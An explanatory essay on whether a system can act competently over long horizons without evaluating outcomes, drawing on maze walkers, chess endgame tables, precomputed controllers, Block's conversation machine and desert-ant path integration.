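# Can a system act competently over long horizons without evaluating outcomes?

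## What it means to evaluate an outcome inside a system

Many systems, living and artificial, reliably bring about results long after their first action. An animal returns to its burrow after hours of foraging, and a chess program wins an endgame that takes fifty moves. Some systems, such as planning programs, do this by internally comparing possible results and picking the actions that lead to the better ones. Much simpler mechanisms sometimes achieve the same results, and biologists, psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about how to tell the cases apart.

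A planner and a wall follower can both get out of a large walled maze, but only the planner evaluates outcomes. It uses a map to trace candidate routes, discards the dead ends, counts the steps in the others and walks the shortest. The wall follower has no map. It keeps its right hand on the wall and turns wherever the wall turns. If every wall connects to the outer boundary, it always gets out, even if that takes several hundred turns. It may walk much further than the planner, but it never computes anything about the exit.

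Research on action selection, the problem of choosing what to do next, covers the same range. Bryson, Prescott and Seth's *Modeling Natural Action Selection* describes a range from simple lookups driven only by the environment to long chains of intentions that provably reach a goal by the best means.

A policy is a rule that maps what a system has observed, and sometimes a stated goal, to an action. A planner and a wall follower both have policies, because the term doesn't specify how the system gets from observation to action. The horizon of a task is the number of dependent decisions between the first action and the outcome that counts, so a thousand independent choices are a thousand short tasks. Outcome evaluation means computing, while acting, how good a possible result is and using that to choose the action.

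### Three measures of competence

"Competent" can mean that a system copes with a long horizon, that it survives many kinds of disturbance, or that it can serve many different goals. A system can easily do well on one of these and badly on another. The wall follower does very well on horizon, since a bigger maze only means a longer walk. It does fairly well on disturbances. If a passage is bricked up, it follows the new wall like any other, but if it is put down beside a free-standing block, it will circle that block forever. It can serve almost no range of goals, because it has no way to take in a request such as fetching a bucket from a particular chamber.

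For a given task, regret is the gap between a policy's performance and the best possible policy's. The wall follower has zero regret if only getting out counts, but its regret may be large if the number of steps also counts.

Biology has an older vocabulary for part of this. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) reviews the philosopher Ernest Nagel's account, which gives two marks of goal-directed processes. These are plasticity (the system can reach the end state by different paths and from different starting points) and persistence (it adjusts internally to stay on course when disturbed). Nagel needed a further condition to exclude a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl. Both marks concern disturbances, so a system can have a great deal of both and still be extremely narrow. In Nagel's own example, the human body very reliably keeps the water content of blood at about 90 percent,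 and the process that does this serves no other goal.

### Four grades of evaluation

Systems also differ in how much they work out about results when they act, as four versions of the maze walker show.

| Grade | What happens at each step | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| Forward evaluation | The system predicts the results of candidate actions and scores them | The planner traces routes on its map and compares their lengths |
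| Stored value | The system reads off a learned number for how well things usually turn out after a state or action, and predicts nothing | A walker has a number for every turning, learned on earlier runs, and takes the turning with the highest |
| Error signal | The system uses the difference between the present state and a set point to choose a correction | A walker with a compass keeps swinging back toward north, where the gate lies |
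| Direct policy | The system goes from observation to action with no forward evaluation, stored value or error signal | The wall follower keeps its hand on the wall |

The grades do not rank systems by success. In most mazes, the compass walker gets stuck in the first pocket closed on its north side, while the wall follower, which is simpler internally, gets out.

Search means generating several candidate actions or plans and choosing among them by a criterion. Forward evaluation normally involves search. Picking the highest of three stored numbers is also search, though a very simple form of it.

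The answer depends on what counts as evaluating an outcome. A strict reader will count only forward evaluation. On that view, stored values are a record of earlier evaluation, and an error signal reflects the current state rather than possible outcomes, so one strong player that runs on stored values is enough to answer yes. A lenient reader will count everything except a direct policy, because stored values rank options by how well they turn out and a shrinking error tracks the distance to a result. This reader will accept only a direct policy as an example of competence without outcome evaluation, and direct policies are hard to certify.

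*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay about a machine that fires a laser at blue things, argues that the robot is misnamed because it simply runs its program and doesn't minimize anything. A control engineer could reply that the robot controls the number of blue objects, with a set point of zero, and fires whenever the number is above zero. Both descriptions fit every shot the robot takes. To choose between them, we would need to know whether anything inside the robot represents the count or the set point. If the program contains only the instruction to fire when blue is in view, the difference between count and set point exists only in the engineer's description, and "direct policy" is the better label.

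An engineer might well build the wall follower around an error signal, the difference between its distance to the wall and arm's length. But that signal measures the machine's position relative to the wall, and the outcome that counts is reaching the gate. A system's grade therefore depends on which outcome is being considered, and the same machine can have an error signal for one outcome and a direct policy for another.

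### Evaluations, targets and world models

Evaluating outcomes is often conflated with having a world model or a target representation. A world model is information in a system that can be used to predict how actions will affect its environment. A target representation is an internal state that represents the outcome the system pursues and guides action toward it.

Psychologists' definitions of goal-directed action tend to combine knowledge of outcomes with goals. *The why, what, where, when and how of goal-directed choice* requires that the agent show knowledge of what its actions cause in the current situation, and that it select and regulate its behavior using goal representations. *GOALIATH*, a paper on the theory of goal-directed behavior, reports a very similar pair of criteria from Heyes and Dickinson. The belief criterion requires evidence that the agent knows how its behavior relates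 to the outcome, and the desire criterion requires evidence that it wants the outcome. The belief amounts to a world model, and the desire comes close to a target. A creature with both has the components for forward evaluation, but having them is not the same as comparing results.

Simple machines can have some of these features without the others. A thermostat has a target and an error signal but almost no world model. A program that predicts where any series of turns in the maze would lead, but has no preference among places, has only a world model. The maze walker that stores a number for every turn evaluates, at least on a lenient definition, but it has no separate state representing the gate. Sending it somewhere else would require teaching it a new set of numbers.

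Targets are also hard to identify by content. According to *In search of a principled theory of the ‘value’ of knowledge*, a goal is an ordinary representation used in a particular way, not a special kind of representation. The same visual image can serve as a belief about how things are at one time and as a state to bring about at another. Finding a representation of the gate inside a system is therefore not enough to show that the representation is a target.

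The ethologist David McFarland sorted systems by this feature, and *Guilty Robots* (2009), a short notice of his book on animal and robot minds, gives his terms. A goal-achieving system can change its behavior, for instance by stopping, once it has reached the goal. A goal-seeking system is designed to work toward a goal but has no representation of it. In a goal-directed system, a representation of the goal informs the behavior. A walker that wanders at random and halts when daylight hits its sensor is goal-achieving, the wall follower is goal-seeking, and the planner is goal-directed. Because McFarland's distinction concerns targets, it does not line up with the four grades. The walker with the learned numbers is only goal-seeking, even though numbers for good and bad results determine its every step.

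According to Okasha, McFarland held that not even human behavior is genuinely goal-directed, apparently because he did not believe in mental representation at all. This fits *Intelligent behavior in animals and robots*, in which McFarland and Bösser judge whether behavior is intelligent by its outcome rather than by the mechanism that produces it. Whether a system must represent a target to be competent over many goals is a separate dispute.

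People disagree about what counts as "goal-directed." Nagel and the biologist Ernst Mayr apply the term to an insect flying toward a light, while researchers in animal cognition use the same insect as their standard example of behavior that is not goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure because it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system. One of the paper's reasons is that neither behavioral nor mechanistic accounts can easily distinguish a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more finely specified version of it. Okasha thinks an objective notion might still be possible if the processes in question share an inner mechanism, most plausibly a representation of the goal state that helps to cause the behavior. Asking whether a system evaluates outcomes avoids some of these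 problems, because one can establish that a program predicts and scores positions without deciding which goal it has, though one must still argue that the scores are about outcomes.

### Where the evaluation sits

Evaluation can happen in the running system, in the process that made it, or in its surroundings. A system that evaluates nothing while it runs may still be competent because of evaluation in one of the other two places.

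Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that rise and sink over the course of the day. They respond mainly to light intensity, but they probably benefit from something that correlates with light, such as avoiding predators. The plankton don't need any internal representation of a predator. Outcomes were compared through natural selection, as animals that moved at the wrong depth left fewer descendants.

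Human designers can do the same job. In *Intelligence by Design*, Bryson (2001) holds that all intelligence relies on search, and that search with limited resources is likely to succeed only when it is already biased toward the right answer. In artificial agents, she argues, this bias comes mainly from engineering. On this view, even a planner gets part of its competence from its designers.

Training is a third way to produce a system that can act without evaluating outcomes. An amortized policy is trained or computed in advance to give immediately the answers that a slower search would give. For example, the planner could solve the maze from every junction and print the correct turns on a card, and a walker who followed the card would make no mistakes without evaluating anything. Behavior cloning trains a policy to predict a demonstrator's actions, without using a reward. Any evaluation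 behind a cloned policy was done by the demonstrator or by whoever chose the demonstrations.

Suppose the planner marks its surroundings by chalking an arrow at each junction on its way out of the maze. Anything that can follow arrows can then leave by the shortest route. This is an example of what biologists call stigmergy, in which lasting changes that earlier behavior made to the environment influence later behavior. Stigmergic Systems' *Introduction to stigmergy* reprints an account by Owen Holland and Chris Melhuish that includes the example of a car on a muddy track. The car's wheels settle into the ruts left by earlier drivers and follow them whatever the present driver intends.

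Holland and Melhuish also describe two ways an insect can string movements together. In some species, each movement sets an internal state that helps to trigger the next. In others, an external cue alone is enough, though this often works only if the cue accompanies successful completion of the previous movement. When it does, the cue serves as the check on whether that movement worked, so the insect doesn't need an internal one.

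Evaluation will not always be located in one identifiable part of a system. In *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, Brooks describes robots built from behaviors that each connect sensing to action. The robots have no planning module, but an observer can see planning in the complete system. So failing to find an evaluator among a system's parts is weak evidence that the system does not evaluate outcomes.

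Scott Garrabrant, a researcher on the theory of agents, published the best-known version of the idea of displaced evaluation in August 2019, in a post on whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He conjectured that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program itself, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to the observer's attention. He provisionally defined agent-like architecture as a world model, a goal, and a search over possible outputs for one that leads to the goal according to the model. *Agent-Structure Problem*, a topic page that collects later work on the question, also notes that the structure usually involves some search procedure.

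The clause about causal history deals with the giant lookup table, a list that pairs every possible observation with an action. The table has hardly any structure, but perhaps nobody can produce a good one without an agent-like search. The clause about attention deals with a trick. A short program that prints every possible table will print the good one somewhere, and then whoever picks it out of the pile has to do the searching. (This is not the same as evaluation in the surroundings. An observer's act of selection changes nothing about how the table behaves.)

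Garrabrant mostly expected that no choice of definitions would make the conjecture true, useful and faithful to its original spirit. If agent-like behavior means whatever only agent-like architecture can produce, the conjecture is true by definition. The same is almost the case if "world model" covers anything that carries information about the environment and "search" covers any process that yields information about outcomes, because reliably hitting a specific outcome then requires both. He did want the architecture to be general enough to include evolution, so that the *Sphex* wasp, which repeats the same routine whenever it meets the same stimulus, could count as the product of a search over the lives of its ancestors. But he also suspected that evolution might not get much beyond *Sphex*-like behavior without building a searcher inside the animal. Unlike the conjecture, that suspicion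 can be supported or weakened by particular cases.

### Three tests

We can seldom tell which grade a system belongs to by watching it succeed. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* appear to survey the ground carefully, then make long detours toward prey, losing sight of it on the way. Okasha cites experiments that found no planning behind these detours, only a rule of thumb for choosing a direction at each moment based on whether horizontal lines are in view. In *Cog as a Thought Experiment*, Dennett (1995) describes the general problem using a law from Valentino Braitenberg, that it is much easier to work out what a machine will do from its parts than to work out its parts from what it does.

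*A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) compares two artificial organisms that evolved in the same simple environment and were equally fit. One had a network in which signals ran only forward, while the other had a network whose elements constrained one another. Albantakis considers only the second, integrated network to be a causally autonomous entity. The comparison shows that systems with quite different internal structures can perform equally well, but Albantakis's claim is about autonomy and does not show that either network evaluated anything.

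The outcome devaluation test is another way to probe a system from the outside. The experimenter makes a result worthless and checks, before any new feedback, whether the behavior that produced it drops. Suppose the walkers learn, while away from the maze, that the gate now opens onto a pit. The planner rescores its routes and stays put. The wall follower sets off as usual, and so does the walker with stored numbers, because nothing has yet revised its numbers. The test therefore separates forward evaluation from stored value well, and psychologists have used it most on rats that press levers for food.

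The psychologist Anthony Dickinson uses two criteria to separate goal-directed action from habit. The first is sensitivity to devaluation. The second is that the animal can learn when the experimenter ties the reward to a different action, which Okasha thinks asks too much. A direct policy can pass the devaluation test without evaluating outcomes, because it may take hunger as one of its observations and stop pressing when hunger is absent. A drop in behavior is therefore weak evidence of evaluation unless the result lost its value in a way that the policy's ordinary inputs do not already cover.

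Retargeting means changing only a system's representation of its target and finding that the system now uses the same skills to pursue the new target. The planner can be retargeted by moving the mark on its map, but the wall follower has no target representation to change. Successful retargeting is strong evidence that a system has a target. It does not establish that the system predicts and evaluates outcomes, because a trained policy that takes a goal as an input can switch goals without predicting anything.

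In the remaining test, researchers read the system's internal states, for example by checking whether a simple program can recover the planned route from a network's activity, or alter those states and watch what the system does next. Reading alone shows that information is present, but not that it affects behavior. Altering the states tests whether the system uses that information. If overwriting the state that seems to represent the gate sends the walker to a different door, that state was serving as a target. However, a clumsy alteration can push a system into conditions that never arise in normal operation, and its behavior may then reflect the damage more than the mechanism.

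## Chess endgame tables and controllers computed in advance

A chess endgame table records a fact about every position with a given small set of pieces, such as which side wins and in how many moves. A program that consults the table plays those endings without error. Endgame tables are a convenient first case because the procedures for filling and reading them are simple enough to follow in full, so we don't have to infer what goes on inside them.

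### Building a table backwards from checkmate

The method, retrograde analysis, starts at the end of the game. To find White's wins, a program first collects every position in which Black is in checkmate and gives it distance 0. It then gives distance 1 to every position with White to move in which some move gives checkmate. Next, it marks positions with Black to move in which every legal move leads to a position already marked as a win for White. The program repeats the last two steps, working further from checkmate each time, until a pass adds no new positions. It does the same for Black's wins, and any position still unmarked is a draw.

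If D is the distance in half-moves (a half-move is one move by one player), White's wins obey these rules:

- In checkmate, D = 0.
- With White to move, D = 1 + the smallest D among the positions White can move to.
- With Black to move, D = 1 + the largest D among the positions Black can move to.

Captures and promotions restrict the order in which a program can solve endings. A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the smaller tables must come first. A promotion swaps a pawn for another piece, so the program has to solve endings without pawns before endings with one pawn, and so on. Lichess' *Op1*, an account of a recent set of tables, reports that a program needs 175 eight-piece endings to solve king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn correctly.

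The longest forced win in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves, counting all the way to mate. Moscow State University found it in 2012, when it generated the complete tables on its Lomonosov supercomputer, according to *On Solving the Problem of 7-Piece Chess Endgames* (Zakharov, Mal’kovskii and Mostyaev, 2019). In ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022), the endgame researcher Marc Bourzutschky points out that White promotes a pawn to a knight after six moves and that the real difficulty lies in the ending that follows. If the count stops at the next capture or promotion, the record is 517 moves, which Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced in 2006.

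ChessBase puts the Lomonosov tables at about 140 terabytes, but revoof gives 100 terabytes in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. Syzygy, a later and free format, is far more compact. According to revoof, its seven-piece tables cover 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position.

The tables for eight-piece endings are unfinished, since there are about 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, roughly ninety times as many as with seven. Lichess offers a 63-tebibyte partial set, covering positions where at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's path to promotion. It holds 1.3 percent of the legal positions but about half of the eight-piece endings that players reach. By 2022, Bourzutschky had worked through the eight-piece endings without pawns and found that the longest win takes 584 moves. Some people had expected more than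 1,000.

In May 2026 Ronald de Man, who created the Syzygy format, described a new program that can in principle produce all 2,520 eight-piece tables on ordinary hardware (*disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, posted as syzygy). It had completed two of them, including the table for six knights against a bare king. De Man expected the full set to need between 1.5 and 2 petabytes and thought storage was a bigger obstacle than computing time.

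### The same play from two different tables

A program with a table of each position's distance to a win lists its legal moves, looks up the position after each one and picks the move with the shortest distance. These distances are stored values. Strictly speaking, the program also predicts one step ahead, because it has to work out which position each move produces. It wouldn't need to do this if the table listed a distance beside every move.

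Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues note in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data* that a table of outcomes lets a program avoid throwing away a win, but that optimal play also requires knowing the distance to the win. Without it, a program could move from one winning position to another and never finish. The best move also depends on which distance the table holds, because the shortest path to mate may differ from the shortest path to a winning capture. Only a table that also takes pawn moves into account reliably handles the rule that allows a draw after fifty moves without a capture or pawn move.

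A short program could turn the distance table into a table of moves by recording the best move in each position, breaking ties by a fixed rule, and deleting the distances. This table is hypothetical, since the published ones hold outcomes and distances. It would give the same moves as the distance table, but it would be a direct policy, because it holds no number for how good any position is and its user looks up a move without comparing alternatives.

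The move-only table makes 549 dependent decisions in a row with zero regret and handles every defence Black can try. A system can therefore act competently over a long horizon without evaluating outcomes as it acts. We also could not tell which of the two tables holds values by watching them play, however long we watched.

The difference between the two tables matters when someone gives the program a different goal. A coach might want it to prolong a won game so that a pupil gets more practice. With distances, the program can pick the winning move that leaves mate furthest away. The move-only table doesn't contain the information needed for this choice. An analyst could reconstruct the distances by playing the table's moves against every defence, but that would be a new computation using the rules of chess, which the program that reads the table never performs.

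The move-only table is still competent at only one goal in one game, and retrograde analysis had to evaluate every position before anyone could create the table.

### A controller that only multiplies

Chess tables need an entry for every position, but some direct policies are much shorter. Suppose a cart sits on a track at a distance x from a mark. At each step a controller chooses a push u, and the next position is x + u. Each step adds a penalty of x² + u², which grows with the distance from the mark and the size of the push. The controller should minimize the total penalty over all future steps.

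Let V(x) be the lowest possible total cost from x. If the cart starts twice as far away, every best push doubles and every cost quadruples, so V(x) must equal Px² for some number P. The best push balances the cost now against the cost from the next position onward:

Px² = the minimum over u of [x² + u² + P(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u + P(x + u) = 0, so u = −Px/(1 + P). Putting this back into the equation and dividing by x² gives P = 1 + P/(1 + P), which simplifies to

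P² = P + 1

This is a very small case of what control engineers call the Riccati equation. Its positive solution is P ≈ 1.618, the golden ratio. Since 1 + P equals P², the fraction P/(1 + P) is just 1/P, or about 0.618, and the best rule is

u = −0.618x

From x = 10 the cart moves to 3.82, then 1.46, then 0.56, for a total cost of about 161.8. Jumping straight to the mark would cost 200, and halving the distance at each step would cost about 166.7. Deriving the controller meant comparing all such alternatives once, on paper. The running controller only multiplies its input by −0.618. It never computes 1.618x², the total cost of continuing from position x.

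The controller has no way to adjust when the cost function changes. If the penalty on pushing doubles, so that the cost of each step is x² + 2u², the same derivation gives P² = P + 2. Then P = 2 and the best rule is u = −0.5x, but the old controller still multiplies x by −0.618. This is a simple version of the outcome devaluation test, although an observer could easily miss the failure because the old rule's total cost is only about 3 percent above the new minimum.

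The cart's destination, zero, is not a variable anywhere in the rule. The rule has one input and one constant. To bring the cart to 5, an engineer has to add something:

u = −0.618(x − 5)

Multiplied out, this is −0.618x + 3.09, which buries the 5 in a constant. If the cart is to go to different places on different days, the engineer needs a variable r and the rule u = −0.618(x − r). Then r is a target representation, and changing it retargets the controller. (It works this neatly because the cart stays wherever it is left, so holding it at any r costs nothing.)

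x could also be called an error signal, because it is the difference between the cart's position and a set point of zero. The set point is a mark painted on the track, and, as with the blue-minimizing robot, nothing inside the machine represents it. If somebody moves the mark five units along the track, the original rule takes the cart to the new place. Neither "direct policy" nor "error signal" implies that the controller weighs a result.

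Broda and Hogger (2006), in *Designing Effective Policies for Minimal Agents*, apply the same division of labor to very simple robots. Each robot follows fixed rules that link what it perceives to an action, and none of the rules refers to the goal. The designers estimate beforehand the reward that each candidate rule set would earn, then install a good one. Broda and Hogger call the result "implicitly goal-oriented." Their motive is practical, since a device for use inside the body may have no room for a planner.

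### Explicit model predictive control

The one-line rule is not enough when there are limits on the push or the position. Engineers often handle such limits with model predictive control. At every step, the controller uses a model to predict a fixed number of steps ahead. It finds the series of pushes that stays within the limits and has the lowest predicted penalty, then carries out only the first push. This is forward evaluation, and it can be too slow for a small processor that has to act quickly.

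Bemporad, Morari and colleagues showed in *The explicit linear quadratic regulator for constrained systems* (2002) how to do the whole calculation in advance for linear systems with a quadratic cost. The best push is a continuous, piecewise linear function of the state, which means that the possible states divide into regions, each with its own linear formula.

Suppose, for example, that the cart's controller can push no harder than 1 in either direction. The formula −0.618x reaches that limit when x is 1.618 or −1.618, so the finished controller has three regions. It pushes with −1 when x is above 1.618, with +1 when x is below −1.618, and with −0.618x in between.

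According to MathWorks' *Explicit MPC*, documentation for a commercial version, the running controller finds the region that contains the current state, looks up two stored constants, F and G, and computes u = Fx + G. If rounding error leaves the state outside every region, MathWorks' controller uses a stored formula and flags the answer as suboptimal. No step predicts or scores a result. Some versions use a "search tree" to find the region, but the tree indexes states, and the controller never generates candidate actions.

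An earlier paper on the method, *The explicit solution of model predictive control via multiparametric quadratic programming*, notes that the new controller has all the stability and performance properties of the original. So again two systems behave the same way, although the original evaluates outcomes at every step and the new one never does. Unlike the move-only chess table, both controllers are ordinary engineering. Recent work applies precomputed controllers to spacecraft rendezvous and to a distillation column.

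A controller computed in advance needs memory to store its regions. Each region corresponds to a combination of limits that the best plan runs up against, and with m limits there are up to 2^m combinations, as *Automatic Generation of Explicit Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2025) explains. The cart's two limits would give four combinations, but it cannot push fully left and fully right at once, which leaves three. If a controller plans ten steps ahead, the same two limits apply at each step, so there are up to 2^20 combinations, or just over a million. Most of them never occur, and programs find the regions that do one by one without listing the rest, so the count is often manageable for small problems.

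It still grows quickly. Mihai, Stoican and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit MPC for the constrained zonotope case with low-rank matrix updates*, report that the work of listing the regions grows exponentially with both the dimension of the system and the prediction horizon. *Towards Fewer Control Laws via Continuous-Time Multiparametric Programming* (2026) attributes part of the growth to imposing limits separately at each sampling time, and avoids that part by treating time as continuous.

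Looking up an answer takes far fewer resources than storing all the answers. In the spacecraft design from *Certifiable Explicit Model Predictive Control for Spacecraft Rendezvous under Bounded Disturbances* (2026), the number of tests needed to find a region grows only logarithmically with the number of regions.

Designers can keep the target adjustable by including it as another variable when they compute the regions. A change in the objective function is harder to accommodate because it changes the regions themselves. In *Fixed Complexity Explicit Model Predictive Control*, Jones and Zeilinger show a problem with two state variables and one input that has 11, 39 or 315 regions, depending on the weight given to the input.

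### Block's conversation machine

The best-known lookup table in philosophy is a thought experiment from Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). In it, programmers list every sensible conversation that a person could type in an hour. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each reply, it does the same with the conversations that match everything typed so far. In Block's view, the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster," even though it would respond sensibly to anything.

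Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly. Whether the machine evaluates outcomes is a separate and easier question. It doesn't, because it matches strings without comparing results. Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, replies that the machine's linguistic behavior, rather than its inner workings, shows that it lacks intelligence. That reply doesn't help distinguish the two chess tables, which are built to behave identically.

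Block's machine may be too big to exist. He supposes that there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains a hundred of them, which makes 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his argument is about what the concept of intelligence means. He also suggests ways to make the machine smaller, such as limiting its vocabulary or using a tree that stores shared openings once, but concedes that these only postpone the combinatorial explosion.

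The objection does not refute the logical point, and the seven-piece tables show that a table can be built and perform very well in a small enough world. But the objection makes a table a much weaker explanation of competence in a rich world. An animal or a network that copes with a vast range of new situations is not reading from a complete list of them. A proof that lookup tables stop gaining as environments grow also supports this conclusion.

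However, size is a problem for policies that list every case, not for direct policies in general. The rule u = −0.618x covers infinitely many positions with one number. When good actions follow a regular pattern, a policy can use that pattern instead of listing cases.

Compressing an endgame table can also mean that some evaluation has to happen when the table is used. Gomboc and colleagues compared ways to store the outcomes of all endings with three to five pieces. A plain file took about 113,000 mebibytes, a network of yes-or-no tests on the position took 786, and Syzygy took 378. Syzygy saves space partly by running a small search through possible captures whenever a program looks up an outcome, and its lookups took about ten times as long as the network's.

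The remaining objection is that the makers evaluated the outcomes. Block agrees that the conversation machine shows only its programmers' intelligence. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. But he denies that this is true of every designed machine, because if designers built in general methods of learning and problem solving, the intelligence would belong to the machine.

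Block also distinguishes the conversation machine from a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible answers because a person at the other end hears the questions and thinks about them, whereas the machine's programmers never hear the questions. He gives a similar example of a man who plays two grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. The man evaluates nothing, but the grandmasters evaluate positions during the game. With an endgame table, the evaluation ended years before the game. So the objection is right that evaluation took place earlier, but this doesn't refute the claim that the running system evaluates nothing.

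In a note, Block says that a machine produced by cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent, since its processing would be just as simple. By the same reasoning, an accidental copy of the move-only table would win in 549 moves with no evaluation anywhere in its past. Such an accident is extremely unlikely. Even if White had only two moves to choose from at each turn and exactly one was right, guessing all 549 correctly would succeed about once in 10^165 attempts. This is why Garrabrant, in his conjecture, looks for the missing architecture in a table's causal history.

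## How desert ants find their way home

A desert ant's way home depends on where it finds food, so the route can't be stored in advance. The Saharan ant *Cataglyphis fortis* forages alone on salt pans with hardly any landmarks, partly for insects that have died in the heat. On one trip, an ant can walk up to 1,500 meters and get 350 meters or more from its nest, according to *The role of learning-walk related multisensory experience in rewiring visual circuits*. Its outward path winds, but once it has food it runs back in a nearly straight line, often over ground it has never crossed.

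### Adding up the outbound trip

A desert ant finds its way home by path integration. It keeps a running total of its movements, so it always has an estimate of the direction and distance to its starting point. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* (Voegeli, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), the ant gets direction from light in the sky, the wind and the earth's magnetic field, and distance from its strides and the way the ground appears to move past its eyes.

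Suppose the ant walks d meters on a bearing b, measured clockwise from north. Path integration then takes two additions:

- add d sin b to the total for east
- add d cos b to the total for north

The home vector is the same two totals with their signs reversed. The ant can forget the route itself.

An ant that walks 30 meters east and then 40 meters north has an eastward total of 30 and a northward total of 40. Its home vector is 30 meters west and 40 meters south, which is 50 meters on a bearing of about 217 degrees. As the ant runs home, its movements bring both totals back toward zero, and when both reach zero it should be at the nest.

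If somebody picks the ant up at the food and puts it down 20 meters to the east, the nest is 64 meters away on a bearing of 231 degrees. But the ant took no steps while it was being carried, so its totals haven't changed. It still walks 50 meters on a bearing of 217 degrees and arrives 20 meters east of the nest.

The cart with the one-line controller measured its distance from a mark painted on the track. An ant on a salt pan usually can't see its nest, so it has to keep track in its head of where the nest is relative to its current position.

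### Moving the ant and changing its legs

Experimenters have run the displacement test on a salt pan in Tunisia. They followed foraging ants until the ants were about 5, 50 or more than 150 meters from the nest, then caught them and gave each a biscuit crumb. They released some ants where they had caught them and others 60 meters to the side. At a nest with no visible landmarks, both groups ran in the same direction. Displaced ants that had been 50 meters out centered their search a median of 5.9 meters from where the nest would have been if it had moved with them. The ants from beyond 150 meters missed that spot by an average of 14.5 meters. None of the 20 displaced ants from 50 meters found the real nest.

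These errors show that the ant relies on its own totals, but they don't rule out planning. A planner carried off in a closed box would also be wrong about where it was and would walk the same wrong line.

A different displacement is harder to explain if the ant is a planner. Voegeli and colleagues describe an experimenter carrying an ant from the food straight to the nest entrance. Despite the smell of the nest and the nestmates running in and out, the ant hurries away in the direction that would have led from the food to the nest. Its totals return to zero only once it is inside.

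Andel and Wehner (2004), in *Path integration in desert ants, Cataglyphis*, used the same fact to make homing ants run away from home. They had ants repeat a familiar stretch from feeder to nest after they had already run it. Suppose the feeder is 10 meters north of the nest. After one run home, the ant's totals are zero. If the experimenter carries the ant back to the feeder and it runs the same 10 meters again, its totals put it 10 meters south of the nest, so its home vector now points north.

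The biologists Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf tested the step counter in 2006. They trained ants to walk 10 meters along a straight channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder they caught the ants, glued pig bristles to the legs of some as stilts, and cut the legs of others partway down to leave stumps. Each group had 25 ants. The experimenters then put each ant in a parallel channel with a piece of food and noted where it stopped running straight and began to pace back and forth in search of the nest.

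| Legs | Median distance, legs altered at the feeder | Median distance, legs altered before the outbound trip |
|---|---|---|
| Stilts | 15.30 m | 10.55 m |
| Normal | 10.20 m | (not altered) |
| Stumps | 5.75 m | 10.25 m |

The right-hand column comes from a second test. The altered ants went back into the nest and, on a later day, walked to the feeder on their new legs. They now used the same stride length in both directions, and they got the distance right. Something in the ant adds up strides, though the experimenters doubt that ants literally count.

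The direction of the effect is much better established than its size. In a separate set of ants, strides averaged 13.0 millimeters on normal legs, 14.8 on stilts and 8.6 on stumps. A 10-meter trip takes about 770 normal strides, and the same number would carry an ant 11.4 meters on stilts or 6.6 meters on stumps. The ants on stilts went much further than that. The experimenters could close most of the gap only by assuming that these ants ran at 0.48 meters per second, when their measured average was 0.29. Ants also have a second odometer besides stride counting, and *Two distance memories in desert ants* notes that how the two interact to control homing remains unclear.

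### A goal direction in the insect brain

Path integration most likely happens in the central complex, a group of structures along the midline of the insect brain. In 2017, Stone and colleagues proposed a model of how it works there, based on the anatomy of a bee's brain. *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* describes two sets of cells in the model. One represents the current heading on eight axes, 45 degrees apart. The other accumulates a speed signal, and the heading determines how much each cell adds.

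A simplified version shows how this can hold a vector. Each of eight accumulators records how far the ant has gone in one of eight evenly spaced compass directions. When the ant is 30 meters east and 40 meters north of the nest, the north accumulator holds 40, northeast 49.5, east 30 and southeast about −7. The other four hold the same numbers with the signs reversed. (Neurons can't fire at negative rates, so a real circuit needs a baseline.) Around the circle, the values form a wave that peaks in the ant's direction from the nest, and the height of the wave is the ant's distance from the nest, 50 meters. The way home is the direction opposite the peak.

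Two papers from 2024 describe much of the steering half of such a circuit in fruit flies. The flies were held in place and walked on a floating ball, while a bright bar on a screen served as a distant landmark, like the sun. Flies in this setup often pick an arbitrary bearing and keep to it for a long time.

Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, compared two types of fly cell, EPG and FC2. In each type, the position of a patch of activity across the cells represents an angle. In EPG cells, this angle follows the direction the fly is facing. The researchers suspected that FC2 cells hold the direction the fly wants to go. To test this, they suddenly moved the bar by 90 degrees, which to the fly is like being spun around. In trials where the fly then turned back to its old bearing, the EPG activity moved by about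 90 degrees, while the FC2 activity, on average, stayed where it was.

The researchers then used a laser to activate FC2 cells, switching between two places about half the width of the structure apart. If position stands for direction, the two places should correspond to headings roughly 180 degrees apart. Switching places retargeted flies that had light-sensitive channels in these cells. They turned to one heading for the first place and another for the second, and the two headings differed by 166 degrees on average. Control flies without the channels did not switch in this way.

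A third type of cell, PFL3, receives both the heading and the goal and compares them. When Mussells Pires and colleagues activated these cells' outputs on one side of the brain, the flies turned toward that side in about 92 percent of trials. Activating PFL1, a similar-looking type of cell, had no such effect. When the researchers blocked the output of some PFL3 cells, flies could hold fewer of the directions that a training task required.

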